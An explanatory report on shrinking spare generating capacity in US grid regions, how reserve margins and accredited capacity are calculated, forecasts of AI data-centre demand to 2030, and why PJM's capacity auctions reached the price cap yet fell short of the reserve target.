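# Spare power capacity in US regions and the data-centre buildout for AI to 2030

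## How spare power capacity is measured and paid for

Spare power capacity is the generating capacity an electricity grid has left when demand peaks. It matters for artificial intelligence in the United States because AI companies want to connect very large data centres to regional grids whose surplus has been shrinking. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grids. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) attributes most of the demand growth expected over the next ten years to new data centres.

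Thousands of companies, cities and co-operatives own the power plants, long-distance transmission lines and local distribution lines in the US, and there is no single national grid to measure. In regions that account for about two-thirds of the country's electricity use, a grid operator runs the regional grid and its markets. PJM does this for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. In the Southeast and much of the West, utilities run the grid themselves.

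### Why a grid needs more than its forecast peak

Grids can store only a little electricity, so power plants must produce nearly all of it at the moment customers use it. When generation falls short, the frequency of the current drops, and protective equipment disconnects customers in stages until supply and demand balance again (Jagdmann, Betkoski and colleagues, 2021, *Resource Adequacy Primer for State Regulators*). A grid therefore needs enough plants to meet demand in its highest hour, however low average demand is.

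Capacity is the ability to produce power at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt serves roughly 400,000 to 900,000 homes. Energy is capacity used over time. For example, a data centre that draws 100 MW for ten hours consumes 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). A region can have plenty of energy over a year and still run short of capacity on an August evening.

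Electricity demand peaks on late afternoons during summer heat waves in almost every US region, though a few cold regions peak in winter, according to the *Energy Primer* (2024), a handbook from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power. California's record demand, for example, was about 52 GW on September 6, 2022, compared with an average of 25 to 30 GW, according to figures from the California State Assembly. Roughly half of the supply California needed that day is therefore idle in an average hour. Some plants, known as peakers, run only when demand peaks.

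Planners also need something above the forecast peak. The forecast is usually a midpoint, with a 50% chance that actual demand will exceed it, and some plants will be broken down or short of fuel when the peak arrives. The usual measure of this cushion is the reserve margin:

reserve margin = available capacity / peak demand − 1

Suppose a region has 115 GW of available capacity and a forecast peak of 100 GW. Its reserve margin is 115/100 − 1, or 15%. If new data centres add 5 GW to the peak, the margin falls to 115/105 − 1, or about 9.5%. To get back to 15%, the region needs 1.15 × 105 = 120.75 GW, which is 5.75 GW more than it has. Of that, 5 GW would run the data centres and 0.75 GW would be extra reserve. A region with 15 GW of spare capacity therefore does not have room for 15 GW of data centres, because most of that capacity is already needed in case plants fail or demand exceeds the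 forecast.

### One day of shortage in ten years

Most American planners size the margin to meet a standard of one day of shortage in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. They simulate many combinations of weather, demand and plant failures and count the days on which some customers would lose power. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* describes how PJM models a given set of power plants and moves the yearly peak load up or down until the expected count is 0.1. Comparing the capacity of those plants with that load gives the margin the region needs. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) made the criterion binding on planners in the territory of ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, and PJM's requirement is still based on it.

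The standard is crude because it counts only the number of days with outages. A day when ten thousand homes lose power for twenty minutes counts the same as one when a million lose it for ten hours. NERC and the National Academy of Engineering argued in a joint paper, reported by Utility Dive, that traditional models focus too much on peak hours and miss risks that now arise at other times. NERC has since added estimates of the hours of lost supply and the amount of energy customers would go without. Australia plans using only the energy measure, with a limit of 0.002% of demand.

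A region that misses the standard operates with "slimmer reserves and greater level of risk", in the words of PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), but blackouts are not certain. If supply falls short in a given hour, operators can ask the public to use less power, cut off customers who have agreed to interruptions, and lower the voltage. If that is not enough, they order rotating blackouts, in which each group of neighbourhoods typically loses power for 20 to 30 minutes.

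### Rated and accredited capacity

A plant's rated capacity is its full output when everything works. Grid operators discount it for the chance that the plant can't run when a shortage is most likely. The amount they count on is the plant's accredited capacity, which PJM calls unforced capacity, or UCAP. In PJM's July 2026 auction, suppliers offered 180.0 GW of rated capacity, which counted as 139.6 GW of accredited capacity.

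PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* give the share of rated capacity that PJM accepts from each type of plant. (ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability, the statistical method behind the ratings.)

| Type of plant | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
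| Gas, combined cycle (reuses its exhaust heat) | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 67% | 59% |
| Battery, four hours | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% |

Gas plants have a low rating because they depend on pipelines for fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025) explains that PJM's model, which uses weather back to 1993, accounts for plants failing together. When cold weather reduces the gas supply, as in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, the risk rises for every gas plant in the region. The ratings in the table are consistent with this, at 76% for a turbine that can switch to oil and 59% for one that cannot.

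Winter also explains the figures for solar panels and batteries. John Moura of NERC said in Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* that solar output is "virtually zero during winter peak", which typically comes around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. He added that four-hour batteries cannot fully recharge during cold spells that last several days. Coal plants keep fuel on site, but the piles freeze and the ageing units break down more often in winter. Data centres run day and night all year, so they bring the winter peak closer to the summer one. According to PJM in Power Magazine, this has moved still more of its risk into winter.

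The ratings also change with the mix of plants, because each rating reflects the value of adding one more plant of that type. As developers build more wind farms, PJM expects the riskiest days in its model to become calm days, when the whole wind fleet is idle.

If the invented region's figures are all in accredited capacity and it uses PJM's ratings for 2029/30, filling its 5.75 GW gap would take about 7.7 GW of combined-cycle gas plants, 10 GW of four-hour batteries or 82 GW of solar panels. Nobody would fill the gap with solar alone, but these differences mean that readers can learn little about spare capacity from a headline about gigawatts of new plants unless they also know the type of plant.

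Published margins are also hard to compare because they are calculated in different ways. NERC counts plants at their expected output in the peak hour. PJM states its requirement either as rated capacity 20% above the forecast peak or as accredited capacity equal to 94% of that peak. Accredited capacity can be below the peak and still meet the one-in-ten standard because accreditation steeply discounts plants based on their performance in the riskiest hours. Many of those hours are in winter, while the yearly peak usually comes in summer.

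### What a data centre draws, and where

Data centres also have a rated capacity, which is the figure used in announcements and connection requests. Their actual draw is usually lower. Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* lists the reasons: operators fill a site gradually, engineers design in spare capacity, computing work fluctuates, and equipment fails or needs maintenance. Load factor and utilization are often confused. Load factor compares a site's average draw with its own peak draw, whereas utilization compares its draw with the capacity requested for it or the most it could take. A 1,000 MW site that peaks at 800 MW and averages 90% of that peak has a load factor of 90% but uses 72% of its rated capacity.

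The reserve margin depends on how much power data centres draw in the hours when the region is short. If the 5 GW of data centres in the invented region reach only 4 GW at the peak, the margin falls to 10.6% instead of 9.5%. Planners try to allow for this by discounting requests from large loads (single very large customers, today usually data centres). Berkeley Lab (2026), a federal research laboratory, describes discounts for the chance that a project will come online at all, its likely delay, the time it will take to reach full draw, and the ratio of its actual peak to the one it requested. These discounts are guesses about an industry with a short record. If planners discount too little, customers may pay for plants that nobody needs, and if they discount too much, the region runs short.

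A region can also have enough power plants but be unable to serve a particular site because the lines to it are full. *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, defines this congestion as a flow of electricity greater than the physical capacity of the equipment that carries it. A generation shortage affects a whole region for a small number of hours, while congestion affects one part of it, possibly for many hours, and another power plant on the far side of the bottleneck will not help. Relieving it requires a new line or substation, but at least 390 of the nearly 900 transmission projects that NERC tracked had slipped from their original dates. PJM also limits how much capacity each part of its territory can import, so an area behind a weak line can run short of generation while its neighbours have plants to spare.

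### Three ways to pay for plants that rarely run

Somebody has to pay for capacity that stands idle most of the year, and FERC cannot order anyone to build it. State and local regulators have authority over whether a region has enough capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026). States have adopted different arrangements.

In the regional wholesale markets, plant owners offer power at a price, and the grid operator generally accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. The last offer it needs sets the price for everyone at that location, so prices rise as demand grows and less efficient plants start up. A peaker, which runs only when demand is high, may not earn enough from these prices to cover its costs. If it costs $100,000 per megawatt each year before fuel and runs for 50 hours, it must earn an average of $2,000 per MWh above its fuel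 cost to break even. If prices stay below that level, or a mild summer leaves the plant idle, its owner has a shortfall that economists call "missing money".

A capacity market fills the gap with a second payment. PJM, New York, New England and the Midwestern operator MISO hold auctions in which owners promise to have their plants available in a future delivery year, which in PJM runs from June to May. Customers can also sell a promise to use less power. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and pays every accepted seller the same price, except in areas where transmission limits force a higher one. At a hypothetical price of $100 per megawatt-day, a plant with 500 MW of accredited capacity earns $18.25 million a year whether or not it runs, but its owner pays penalties if it fails to deliver when called. Utilities buy the capacity and pass the cost on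 in customers' bills. A shortage raises the auction price, ideally early enough for someone to build new capacity in response. PJM's prices have recently reached their cap.

Texas has an energy-only market, with no capacity auction. Plants earn money only from selling energy and services that keep the grid stable, so the state relies on very high prices in a few hours of tight supply to attract investors. Hourly prices spike when a shortage occurs, though investors can see one building in the prices of contracts for future months. The usual criticism is that this system provides too little spare capacity. Brattle, a consultancy, concluded in 2013 that energy-only markets will not generally produce the margins needed to meet the one-in-ten standard, especially where regulators cap prices. Texas regulators did not accept that the standard was the right test. According to ERCOT (2017), they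 instructed that two other margins be published instead: the economically optimal one, beyond which another plant costs more than the outages it prevents, and the one that the market would sustain by itself.

In Georgia and most of the Southeast, a regulated utility owns both the power plants and the lines. The utility forecasts demand and plans how to meet it, a state commission approves the spending, and customers repay the cost, plus a profit, through their bills. Plants are easier to finance because their revenue doesn't depend on a few hours of very high prices, but customers carry more of the risk if demand falls short of the forecast. A shortage is also harder to see from outside because no auction prices capacity. It becomes visible when the utility refuses to connect a new data centre or offers a connection date several years away.

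The table shows which system each region uses. The margins come mainly from NERC. Regions count capacity differently, so a higher margin does not by itself mean a safer grid.

| Region (grid operator) | How it pays for capacity | Planning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest (PJM) | Capacity market | 18.6–26.3%, required |
| Midwest (MISO) | Capacity market, alongside many regulated utilities | 8.1% in summer to 26.2% in spring, required |
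| New York (NYISO) | Capacity market | 24.4% for 2025/26, required |
| New England (ISO-NE) | Capacity market | 13.0–13.4%, required |
| Texas (ERCOT) | Energy-only market | 13.75%, a target |
| Central plains (SPP) | Utilities' own plants and contracts | 19%, required |
| California (CAISO) | Utilities' plants and contracts under state rules | 17.5%, set by the state |
| Georgia and neighbouring states (none) | Regulated utilities | 15%, NERC's default |
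| Pacific Northwest (none) | Private and public utilities, federal dams | 15.5–17.8%, a guideline |

Data-centre demand is driving changes to these arrangements. PJM (2026) is considering three designs for its market. The first would keep reliability the same for everyone and cover most demand with long-term commitments. The second would let reliability differ between customers or places. The third would rely on energy prices, with a smaller capacity market as a backstop. New England's grid operator is working on rules under which new large loads would bring their own generation and be left out of the capacity the region buys for everyone else. Day Pitney, a law firm that follows these proceedings, expects the details in 2027.

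## National estimates of spare capacity and data-centre demand to 2030

Goldman Sachs estimated in November 2025 that US spare capacity at the summer peak had fallen from 26% to 19% in five years as data centres used more power. Eight of 13 regional grids were already at or below 15%, the level Goldman calls critically tight, which left them vulnerable to price spikes or shortages (Murtaugh 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI Race*). The bank warned that the national figure could also fall below 15% by 2030 if AI kept growing at its current pace, while China would have about 400 GW to spare. In January 2026 Samantha Dart, Goldman's co-head of commodities research, said that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030 (Carrier Management 2026).

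The national average is above 15% because the other five regions have much more spare capacity. Most of that surplus can't reach a data centre in a region with little, because the lines between regions can carry only limited power.

The 15% line reflects the margin grid operators typically aim for, although MISO's summer requirement is well below it and PJM's is above it. Goldman calls its measure "effective" spare capacity, but press reports of the note do not give the discount Goldman applies to each type of plant. The discounts are probably steep, because NERC's margins for the same regions are much higher.

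### NERC's long-term assessment

NERC builds its yearly long-term assessment from forecasts that utilities and grid operators submit. In the 2025 edition, published in January 2026, NERC projects that summer peak demand in the US, Canada and a small part of Mexico will rise by 224 GW over ten years. That is 24% of the 2025 peak, as Utility Dive noted. A year earlier, NERC had projected growth of only 132 GW. It now expects winter peak demand to rise by 245 GW. Over the same decade, owners may retire more than 105 GW of existing plants. Solar panels and batteries make up two-thirds of the capacity in development, and they contribute less to meeting demand in winter.

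NERC rates each area by comparing its reserve margin with its target and by using simulations of every hour of 2027 and 2029. An area is at high risk if it misses its official target, or if the simulations show more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year (equivalent to one day in ten years) or more than 0.002% of energy demand unmet. An area that passes those tests is still at elevated risk if the simulations show at least 0.1 hours of shortage a year or at least 0.0002% of demand unmet, or if it could run short in a plausible spell of extreme weather.

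By these tests, 13 of the 23 areas are at elevated or high risk at some point between 2026 and 2030. The eight at elevated risk are New England, New York, the central plains, the Carolinas and four areas in Canada. The table shows the five at high risk.

| Area | Reserve margin, 2026 | Reserve margin, 2030 | Target, 2030 | Hours of shortage, 2029 | High risk from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest (MISO) | 11.0% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6 | 2028 |
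| Mid-Atlantic (PJM) | 29.7% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 10.0 | 2029 |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 28.2% | 29.9% | 13.8% | 3.6 | 2029 |
| Pacific Northwest (winter) | 30.2% | 15.7% | 15.5% | not comparable | 2029 |
| Great Basin | 36.3% | 15.2% | 12.3% | not comparable | 2029 |

In PJM, the ten hours of shortage would leave about 67,600 MWh of demand unmet, an average of 6.8 GW during those hours. PJM would still supply more than 99.99% of the energy its customers wanted that year. The simulations for the two western areas show 85 and 310 hours of shortage, but these figures are not probability-weighted averages, so they can't be compared with the others.

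Texas is at high risk even though its margin stays near 30%. A 2025 state law lets ERCOT order new large loads to cut their use in an emergency, and ERCOT counts those possible cuts towards its margin. Together with other agreed reductions, they total 13.3 GW in 2026 and 53.1 GW in 2030. Much of the apparent spare capacity in 2030 is therefore demand that ERCOT could cut. The hourly simulation also covers winter cold and summer evenings after sunset, which a margin calculated at the yearly peak misses.

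On margins alone, NERC's figures look much less alarming than Goldman's. Of the 15 US assessment areas, only MISO has a margin below 15% in 2026, and only MISO and PJM do in 2030. In May 2026 Goldman described Florida, New England and Tennessee as already critically tight, but NERC gives them margins of about 27%, 18% and 19% for that year. The two organisations must be counting capacity or demand differently, so Goldman's eight tight regions are best read as the result of a stricter private measure, not as regions that miss their official targets.

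The 2025 assessment is also becoming outdated because it relies mainly on forecasts from July 2025. As of early December 2026, NERC has not published the next edition, which will use data from July 2026. Since the July 2025 forecasts, ERCOT and PJM have prepared new ones in which some large near-term projects are delayed or removed, while requests for later years keep growing. NERC has also re-run the Midwest case with about 25 GW of fast-tracked plants and found a lower risk, according to T&D World's *NERC Analysis Indicates Reduced Risk in MISO Under Assumed Resource Additions*. In the previous edition, NERC overstated the Midwest's near-term risk because MISO submitted mismatched data.

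In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, prepared for four environmental groups, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that NERC is too pessimistic. NERC counts a new power plant only once it has signed a final agreement to connect, but it counts data centres at an earlier stage of commitment. Power projects without agreements often fail, and in some cases as much as 85% of the capacity that joins the queue never connects. Even after applying past failure rates, Brooks and colleagues find enough plants likely to connect to remove most of the projected shortfalls in 2030.

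They also object that NERC counts only imports under firm contract. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it on to the central plains. But NERC has a reason for leaving out such help, because neighbours can't promise it when the same storm may leave them short too. The point about plants is stronger, but it depends on those plants being finished on time. Brooks and colleagues themselves find that delays to wind and solar projects would bring back shortfalls across large parts of the Midwest, Southeast and West.

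### Forecasts of data-centre demand

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives demand of 31 GW in 2025, 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. The last figure comes from multiplying two others. Goldman expects American data centres to have about 95 GW of capacity by the end of 2027 and assumes that they will use 70% of it:

95 GW × 0.70 = 66.5 GW

The 70% matters a great deal. At 60% the same buildings would draw 57 GW, and at 80% they would draw 76 GW.

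The capacity figure comes from the data company Aterio, which tracks individual sites through permits, company announcements and satellite images. Goldman then discounts the sites' schedules for delays. Even after the discount, companies would have to complete 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, which is more than four times the 8.5 GW they completed in 2025. They completed 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, so they would need to average 3.8 GW in each of the remaining three quarters to meet that year's forecast.

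Goldman forecasts that data centres will account for 8.5% of the national summer peak in 2027, up from 4.1% in 2025. It sees the greatest risk in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, where few power plants are planned relative to the expected demand. Those regions may have to turn some data centres away. Goldman expects only slight tightening in Texas and Georgia because developers there are building many new plants. NERC is also worried about PJM, the Midwest and the Northwest, and it rates Georgia's area at normal risk. Goldman's regional outlook runs to 2027 and NERC's high-risk rating for Texas begins in 2029, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

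EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, measures energy over a year instead of power at one time. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) estimates that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. EPRI sorts planned projects by how far they have progressed and assumes a different completion rate in each of three scenarios:

| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
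|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The range in energy terms is roughly 380 to 790 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) a year, or an average draw of 43 to 90 GW. Goldman's forecast of 66 GW by 2027 is near the middle of that range, so it is about the level EPRI's medium scenario projects for 2030.

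Part of the gap comes from different estimates of current use. EPRI puts data-centre use in 2024 at 177 to 192 TWh, an average of 20 to 22 GW, while Goldman's figure for 2025 is 31 GW. A year of growth explains only some of the difference. No one meters all American data centres as a group, so even current use has to be estimated. EPRI attributes only 15% to 25% of its 2024 total to AI, though that share is growing quickly.

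Utilities' forecasts are higher. Brooks and colleagues calculate that the utility forecasts behind NERC's assessment include about 90 GW of data-centre growth in the US from 2025 to 2030. They prefer an estimate by the bank TD Cowen that chip supply would limit growth to 65 GW. An advantage of a limit based on chips is that developers can't inflate it by announcing more sites. But Goldman expects 35 GW of growth in the first two of those five years. If that happens, growth would then have to slow sharply to stay under TD Cowen's limit.

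These forecasts have all changed quickly. EPRI's projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because companies announced many projects in the 18 months before the revision. In *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026), EPRI's Thomas Wilson says a much more efficient server would do little to lower demand before 2028, because manufacturers would need time to produce it in large numbers. Forecasts to 2030 depend mostly on how many of the announced data centres open and when.

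### Duplicate requests and late projects

Developers often apply for power in several regions at once and build only at the site with the best terms. Suppose a company wants one 600 MW data centre and applies to utilities in Ohio, Texas and Georgia. Each utility receives a request for 600 MW, so adding up the requests counts the project as 1,800 MW of demand. The utilities may not know about one another's requests, since a customer has little reason to reveal its other options.

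Discounting duplicate requests can correct the national demand forecast but still leave a region short of power. For example, a developer might request 600 MW from each of three utilities in different regions but plan to build in only one. If each utility gives the project a one-in-three chance and plans for 200 MW, the national total is the correct 600 MW. But the region where the project is built will have 400 MW too little, and the other two will each have 200 MW too much.

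Utilities have mixed incentives to remove doubtful requests. Brooks and colleagues point out that many regulated utilities earn a profit on what they build, so a high forecast helps them justify more plants and lines. NERC tries to exclude speculation by counting only data centres that have made development commitments. John Moura of NERC told Power Magazine that this meant "taking quite a bit of a haircut" from the full list. The count can still include projects that are never built, because a developer can make early commitments at two sites and then abandon one.

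Genuine projects also run late. Goldman found that, in the past, about 72% of the data-centre capacity due within four quarters opened on time. It now assumes about 60% for the next year and 50% over the next two years. Shortages of equipment and labour are the most common causes of delay. A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate found that about a third of the data centres due that year might be late or never open.

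These rates measure whether projects open on time, and many of the missing projects will still open later. If half of a region's planned 10 GW of data centres opens a year late, peak demand in the first year is 5 GW lower than planned, but the region needs the full 10 GW a year later. The delay gives power companies more time to finish plants, provided the plants are not late too. NERC's last two long-term assessments both found that new capacity had fallen short of projections because of connection delays and unexpected retirements.

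### Calm seasons in 2026 and a poor outlook for 2030

NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) found enough capacity for normal summer peaks in all 23 areas. Companies had added more than 58 GW of resources in a year, while forecast peak demand had grown by 11 GW. Solar panels were the largest addition, with 30.5 GW of rated capacity that NERC expected to supply 16.4 GW at the peak. Several regions had lowered their demand forecasts because large loads were connecting more slowly than planned.

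Only New England, Saskatchewan, the Pacific Northwest and a small part of West Texas faced elevated risk in extreme conditions. In Texas as a whole, expected supply rose by 12% and forecast demand fell by 4.5%, partly because ERCOT updated its model to reflect how customers behave at peak times. FERC's *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) also expected adequate reserves everywhere under normal conditions.

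The outlook for the winter of 2026–27 has improved too. A year earlier, peak demand had risen by 20 GW while resources had grown by a net 9.4 GW, mostly from customers who agreed to use less power, according to NRECA's *Surging Power Demand May Strain Parts of U.S. Grid This Winter*. NERC now rates no area at high risk, according to Skinner's (2026) *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*. Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the US Southeast are at elevated risk, but the Pacific Northwest no longer is. New England could still run short of gas, and congested transmission lines could cause problems in parts of the central US.

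FERC is more cautious. It found that the grid has more generation than the previous winter but a smaller margin for error because data-centre demand is surging, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026). Coal and gas plants have also become less reliable. In 2025, coal plants lost 39.8 TWh more potential output to breakdowns and other outages than in 2024, and gas plants lost 19.1 TWh more, according to *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026). The combined increase equals the output of 6.7 GW of plants running at full power for a year.

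New York's grid operator doesn't expect a statewide shortfall until 2033, well after Goldman's date for almost all US grids. The shortfall would be about 225 MW that year and more than 1,850 MW by 2036, according to Walton (2026) in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*. NERC already rates the state at elevated risk because owners plan to retire peaker plants that particular areas need. A single new data centre can draw 100 to 1,000 MW, so one unexpected project or cancellation could shift the 2033 date.

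Power supply can be comfortable in 2026 even if the outlook for 2030 is poor. Seasonal assessments cover the next few months, when most of the relevant plants and data centres already exist. NERC's long-term assessment adds years of demand growth and planned retirements but counts only those new plants with signed agreements. From the same data, it projects that PJM's margin will be 11 percentage points above its target in 2026 and 12 points below it in 2030. Delays to data centres widen this contrast by lowering demand now and adding to it later. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports analysts' view that the quiet summer is only a temporary relief.

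The poor outlook is also less certain than the favourable one, because companies and governments have time to respond. NERC describes its long-term figures as projections of current plans, not predictions. The figures leave out most of the plants that regulators have since allowed to move ahead in the connection queue, including more than 20 GW of summer capacity that MISO expects by 2030. These plants could prevent the Midwestern shortfall if developers finish them on schedule. PJM's shortfall is harder to close, because its margin falls while its target rises, and new solar panels would do little to reduce its winter risk.

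## PJM: capacity auctions that hit the price cap and still fall short

PJM serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, more than any other US grid operator. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. According to Power Magazine, PJM has forecast that peak demand will rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for roughly 30 GW of the increase. Owners have retired about 15 GW of power plants in the region since 2022.

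PJM's last two capacity auctions ended at the highest price the rules allow and still left the region short of its reserve target. PJM's board acknowledged in a letter that this had never happened to PJM as a whole before December 2025 (PJM, 2026).

### How the auction sets a price

PJM starts with a forecast of the highest demand in the delivery year. It multiplies the forecast by a ratio, called the forecast pool requirement, which its reliability model derives from the standard of one day of shortage in ten years. For 2028/29 the sum was:

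165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW of accredited capacity

The ratio combines a 20% reserve margin in rated capacity with an average accreditation of about 78% (1.20 × 0.783 = 0.940). Utilities that arrange capacity for their own customers outside the auction had committed 10,864 MW, so PJM needed to buy about 145,149 MW from everyone else.

It does not simply buy that amount at any price. PJM draws a demand curve that sets how much it will pay per megawatt for each possible quantity. The curve slopes downward, so PJM pays a lot when capacity is scarce and less as reserves grow past the target. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) bases the curve's prices on the larger of these two amounts:

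1.15 × cost of new entry − 0.75 × expected earnings from energy and grid services

0.2 × cost of new entry

The cost of new entry is the yearly income that a new gas turbine would need to cover its construction and other fixed costs. The turbine would also earn money by selling energy, so PJM subtracts part of those expected earnings. For 2028/29, the formula put the top of the curve at about $550 per megawatt-day, according to ROI-NJ's *PJM Interconnection files review proposal to FERC* (2025).

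Plant owners then submit their offers, which PJM ranks from cheapest to most expensive. The clearing price is set where the ranked offers meet the demand curve. If the offers run out before PJM reaches its target, the clearing price is the curve's price at that smaller quantity. PJM also limits how much existing plants can ask for when a few large suppliers could raise the price by withholding capacity, and in July 2026 it applied those limits across the whole region.

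Since the auction for 2026/27, a price cap and a price floor have overridden the top and bottom of the demand curve. PJM agreed on them with the governors of all 13 states after prices jumped, and FERC extended them in April 2026 to cover the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. FERC wanted stable prices while PJM redesigns its market, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). PJM argued that capped prices would still be high enough to keep existing plants open.

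For 2028/29 the cap was $325 and the floor $175. The cap is really a fixed $256.75 per megawatt-day of rated capacity, which PJM converts into accredited capacity by dividing by the rating of a gas turbine:

$256.75 / 0.79 = $325

A year earlier the turbine's rating was 77%, which gave a cap of $333.44. PJM announced the July 2026 result as a 2.5% fall in price, but the fall came entirely from the new turbine rating, and supply was no less scarce.

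### From $28.92 to the cap

The table shows five years of results from PJM's auction report. The reserve margins are in rated capacity and include utilities that supply themselves.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Reserve target | Reserve obtained | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
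| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The price rose more than ninefold between the first two years. PJM met its target in both, but its surplus over the target shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.7. Prices in a capacity auction can move this sharply because nobody can build a plant within a few months, and PJM wants nearly the same reserve whatever it costs. Total cost rose partly because PJM was buying for more customers. The utility area that covers most of Virginia's data centres had been supplying itself and rejoined the auction that year. PJM changed its method of accreditation at the same time.

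In the auction for 2026/27, PJM bought only 139 MW more capacity than it required, according to its *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025), and the price still reached the cap. The next two auctions fell short, by 6,516 MW of accredited capacity for 2027/28 and 6,831 MW for 2028/29.

The bill for 2028/29 is the price multiplied by the days in the year and the capacity bought:

$325 × 365 × 138,318 MW = $16.4 billion

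That is about $245 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay a large share of it. Customers as a whole will probably pay less than this total, because some utilities own plants or signed contracts at prices other than the auction's. FirstEnergy, a utility company, told FERC that the July 2024 auction would raise its customers' bills by 11% to 20%, Utility Dive reported. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimates that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW factory will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

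The same price is a minor expense for an AI company. A data centre that draws 1,000 MW at the peak needs about 940 MW of accredited capacity, which costs around $112 million a year at $325 per MW-day, while building the site and filling it with chips costs tens of billions of dollars. The auction price is therefore unlikely to send many AI companies elsewhere. An auction shortfall does not stop a data centre from connecting either. The utility connects it if the lines can carry the power, which leaves a smaller reserve for all customers.

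### Why high prices brought so little new capacity

In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought 525 MW of new capacity, with 317 MW from new plants and 208 MW from upgrades to existing or planned ones. That was less than 0.4% of the total, and down from 774 MW in the previous auction. The total grew by 3.7 GW, mostly because PJM raised the accreditation of gas plants and more existing plants took part. Coal capacity fell by 2.9 GW as owners closed plants or converted them to gas.

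PJM's auctions fall short partly because they come too late. PJM means to hold each one more than three years before the delivery year, to give developers time to build. It held the July 2026 auction only 23 months ahead, and the wait for a gas turbine alone can be longer than that. In a statement published by FERC, a commissioner traces the delay to a 2016 complaint that eventually led FERC to halt PJM's auctions. PJM has since been running them back to back to catch up.

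A new plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. PJM stopped taking ordinary applications for several years while it worked through a backlog, and began its first regular cycle under a new process in April 2026, according to FERC (2026). The last group of backlogged projects is due to finish negotiating agreements in February 2027. A developer who decided to look at building in PJM after seeing the July 2024 price therefore had to wait almost two years to enter the normal process. Connection costs can also change during that process. Utility Dive reported that RWE, the developer of a 125 MW solar and battery project in Maryland, discovered large, unexpected charges for grid upgrades after several rounds of studies. FERC rejected RWE's complaint, but its chairman, Laura Swett, said the case raised wider concerns about how the country will build the generation it needs. PJM now has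 a temporary fast track for up to ten large, state-sponsored projects.

Power producers and some analysts put more weight on the cap. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be worth building. PJM partly agrees, writing in its auction report that a cap below the demand curve can reduce investment and therefore supply.

PJM reran the July auction without the price cap to test its effect. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, where the lines can bring in less power from outside. The total cost rose by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion. PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more, because the rest of the 138,065 MW of year-round capacity that owners offered had already sold under the cap.

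This shows that the cap did not exclude any significant amount of capacity that was ready to sell in July. It can't show how many projects never reached the auction because their developers expected the cap to stay, and PJM says it does not know how sellers would have behaved without one. The $555 figure comes from PJM's demand curve, which is set by a formula. When supply falls this far short, the price ends up around the top of that curve, so the figure is not bidders' estimate of what a new plant would cost.

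A small amount of capacity went unsold because PJM buys capacity for the full year, not because of price. A seller that can perform only in winter must pair with one that can perform only in summer. About 870 MW of winter capacity from wind farms had no summer match, even though most of the risk in PJM's model is now in winter.

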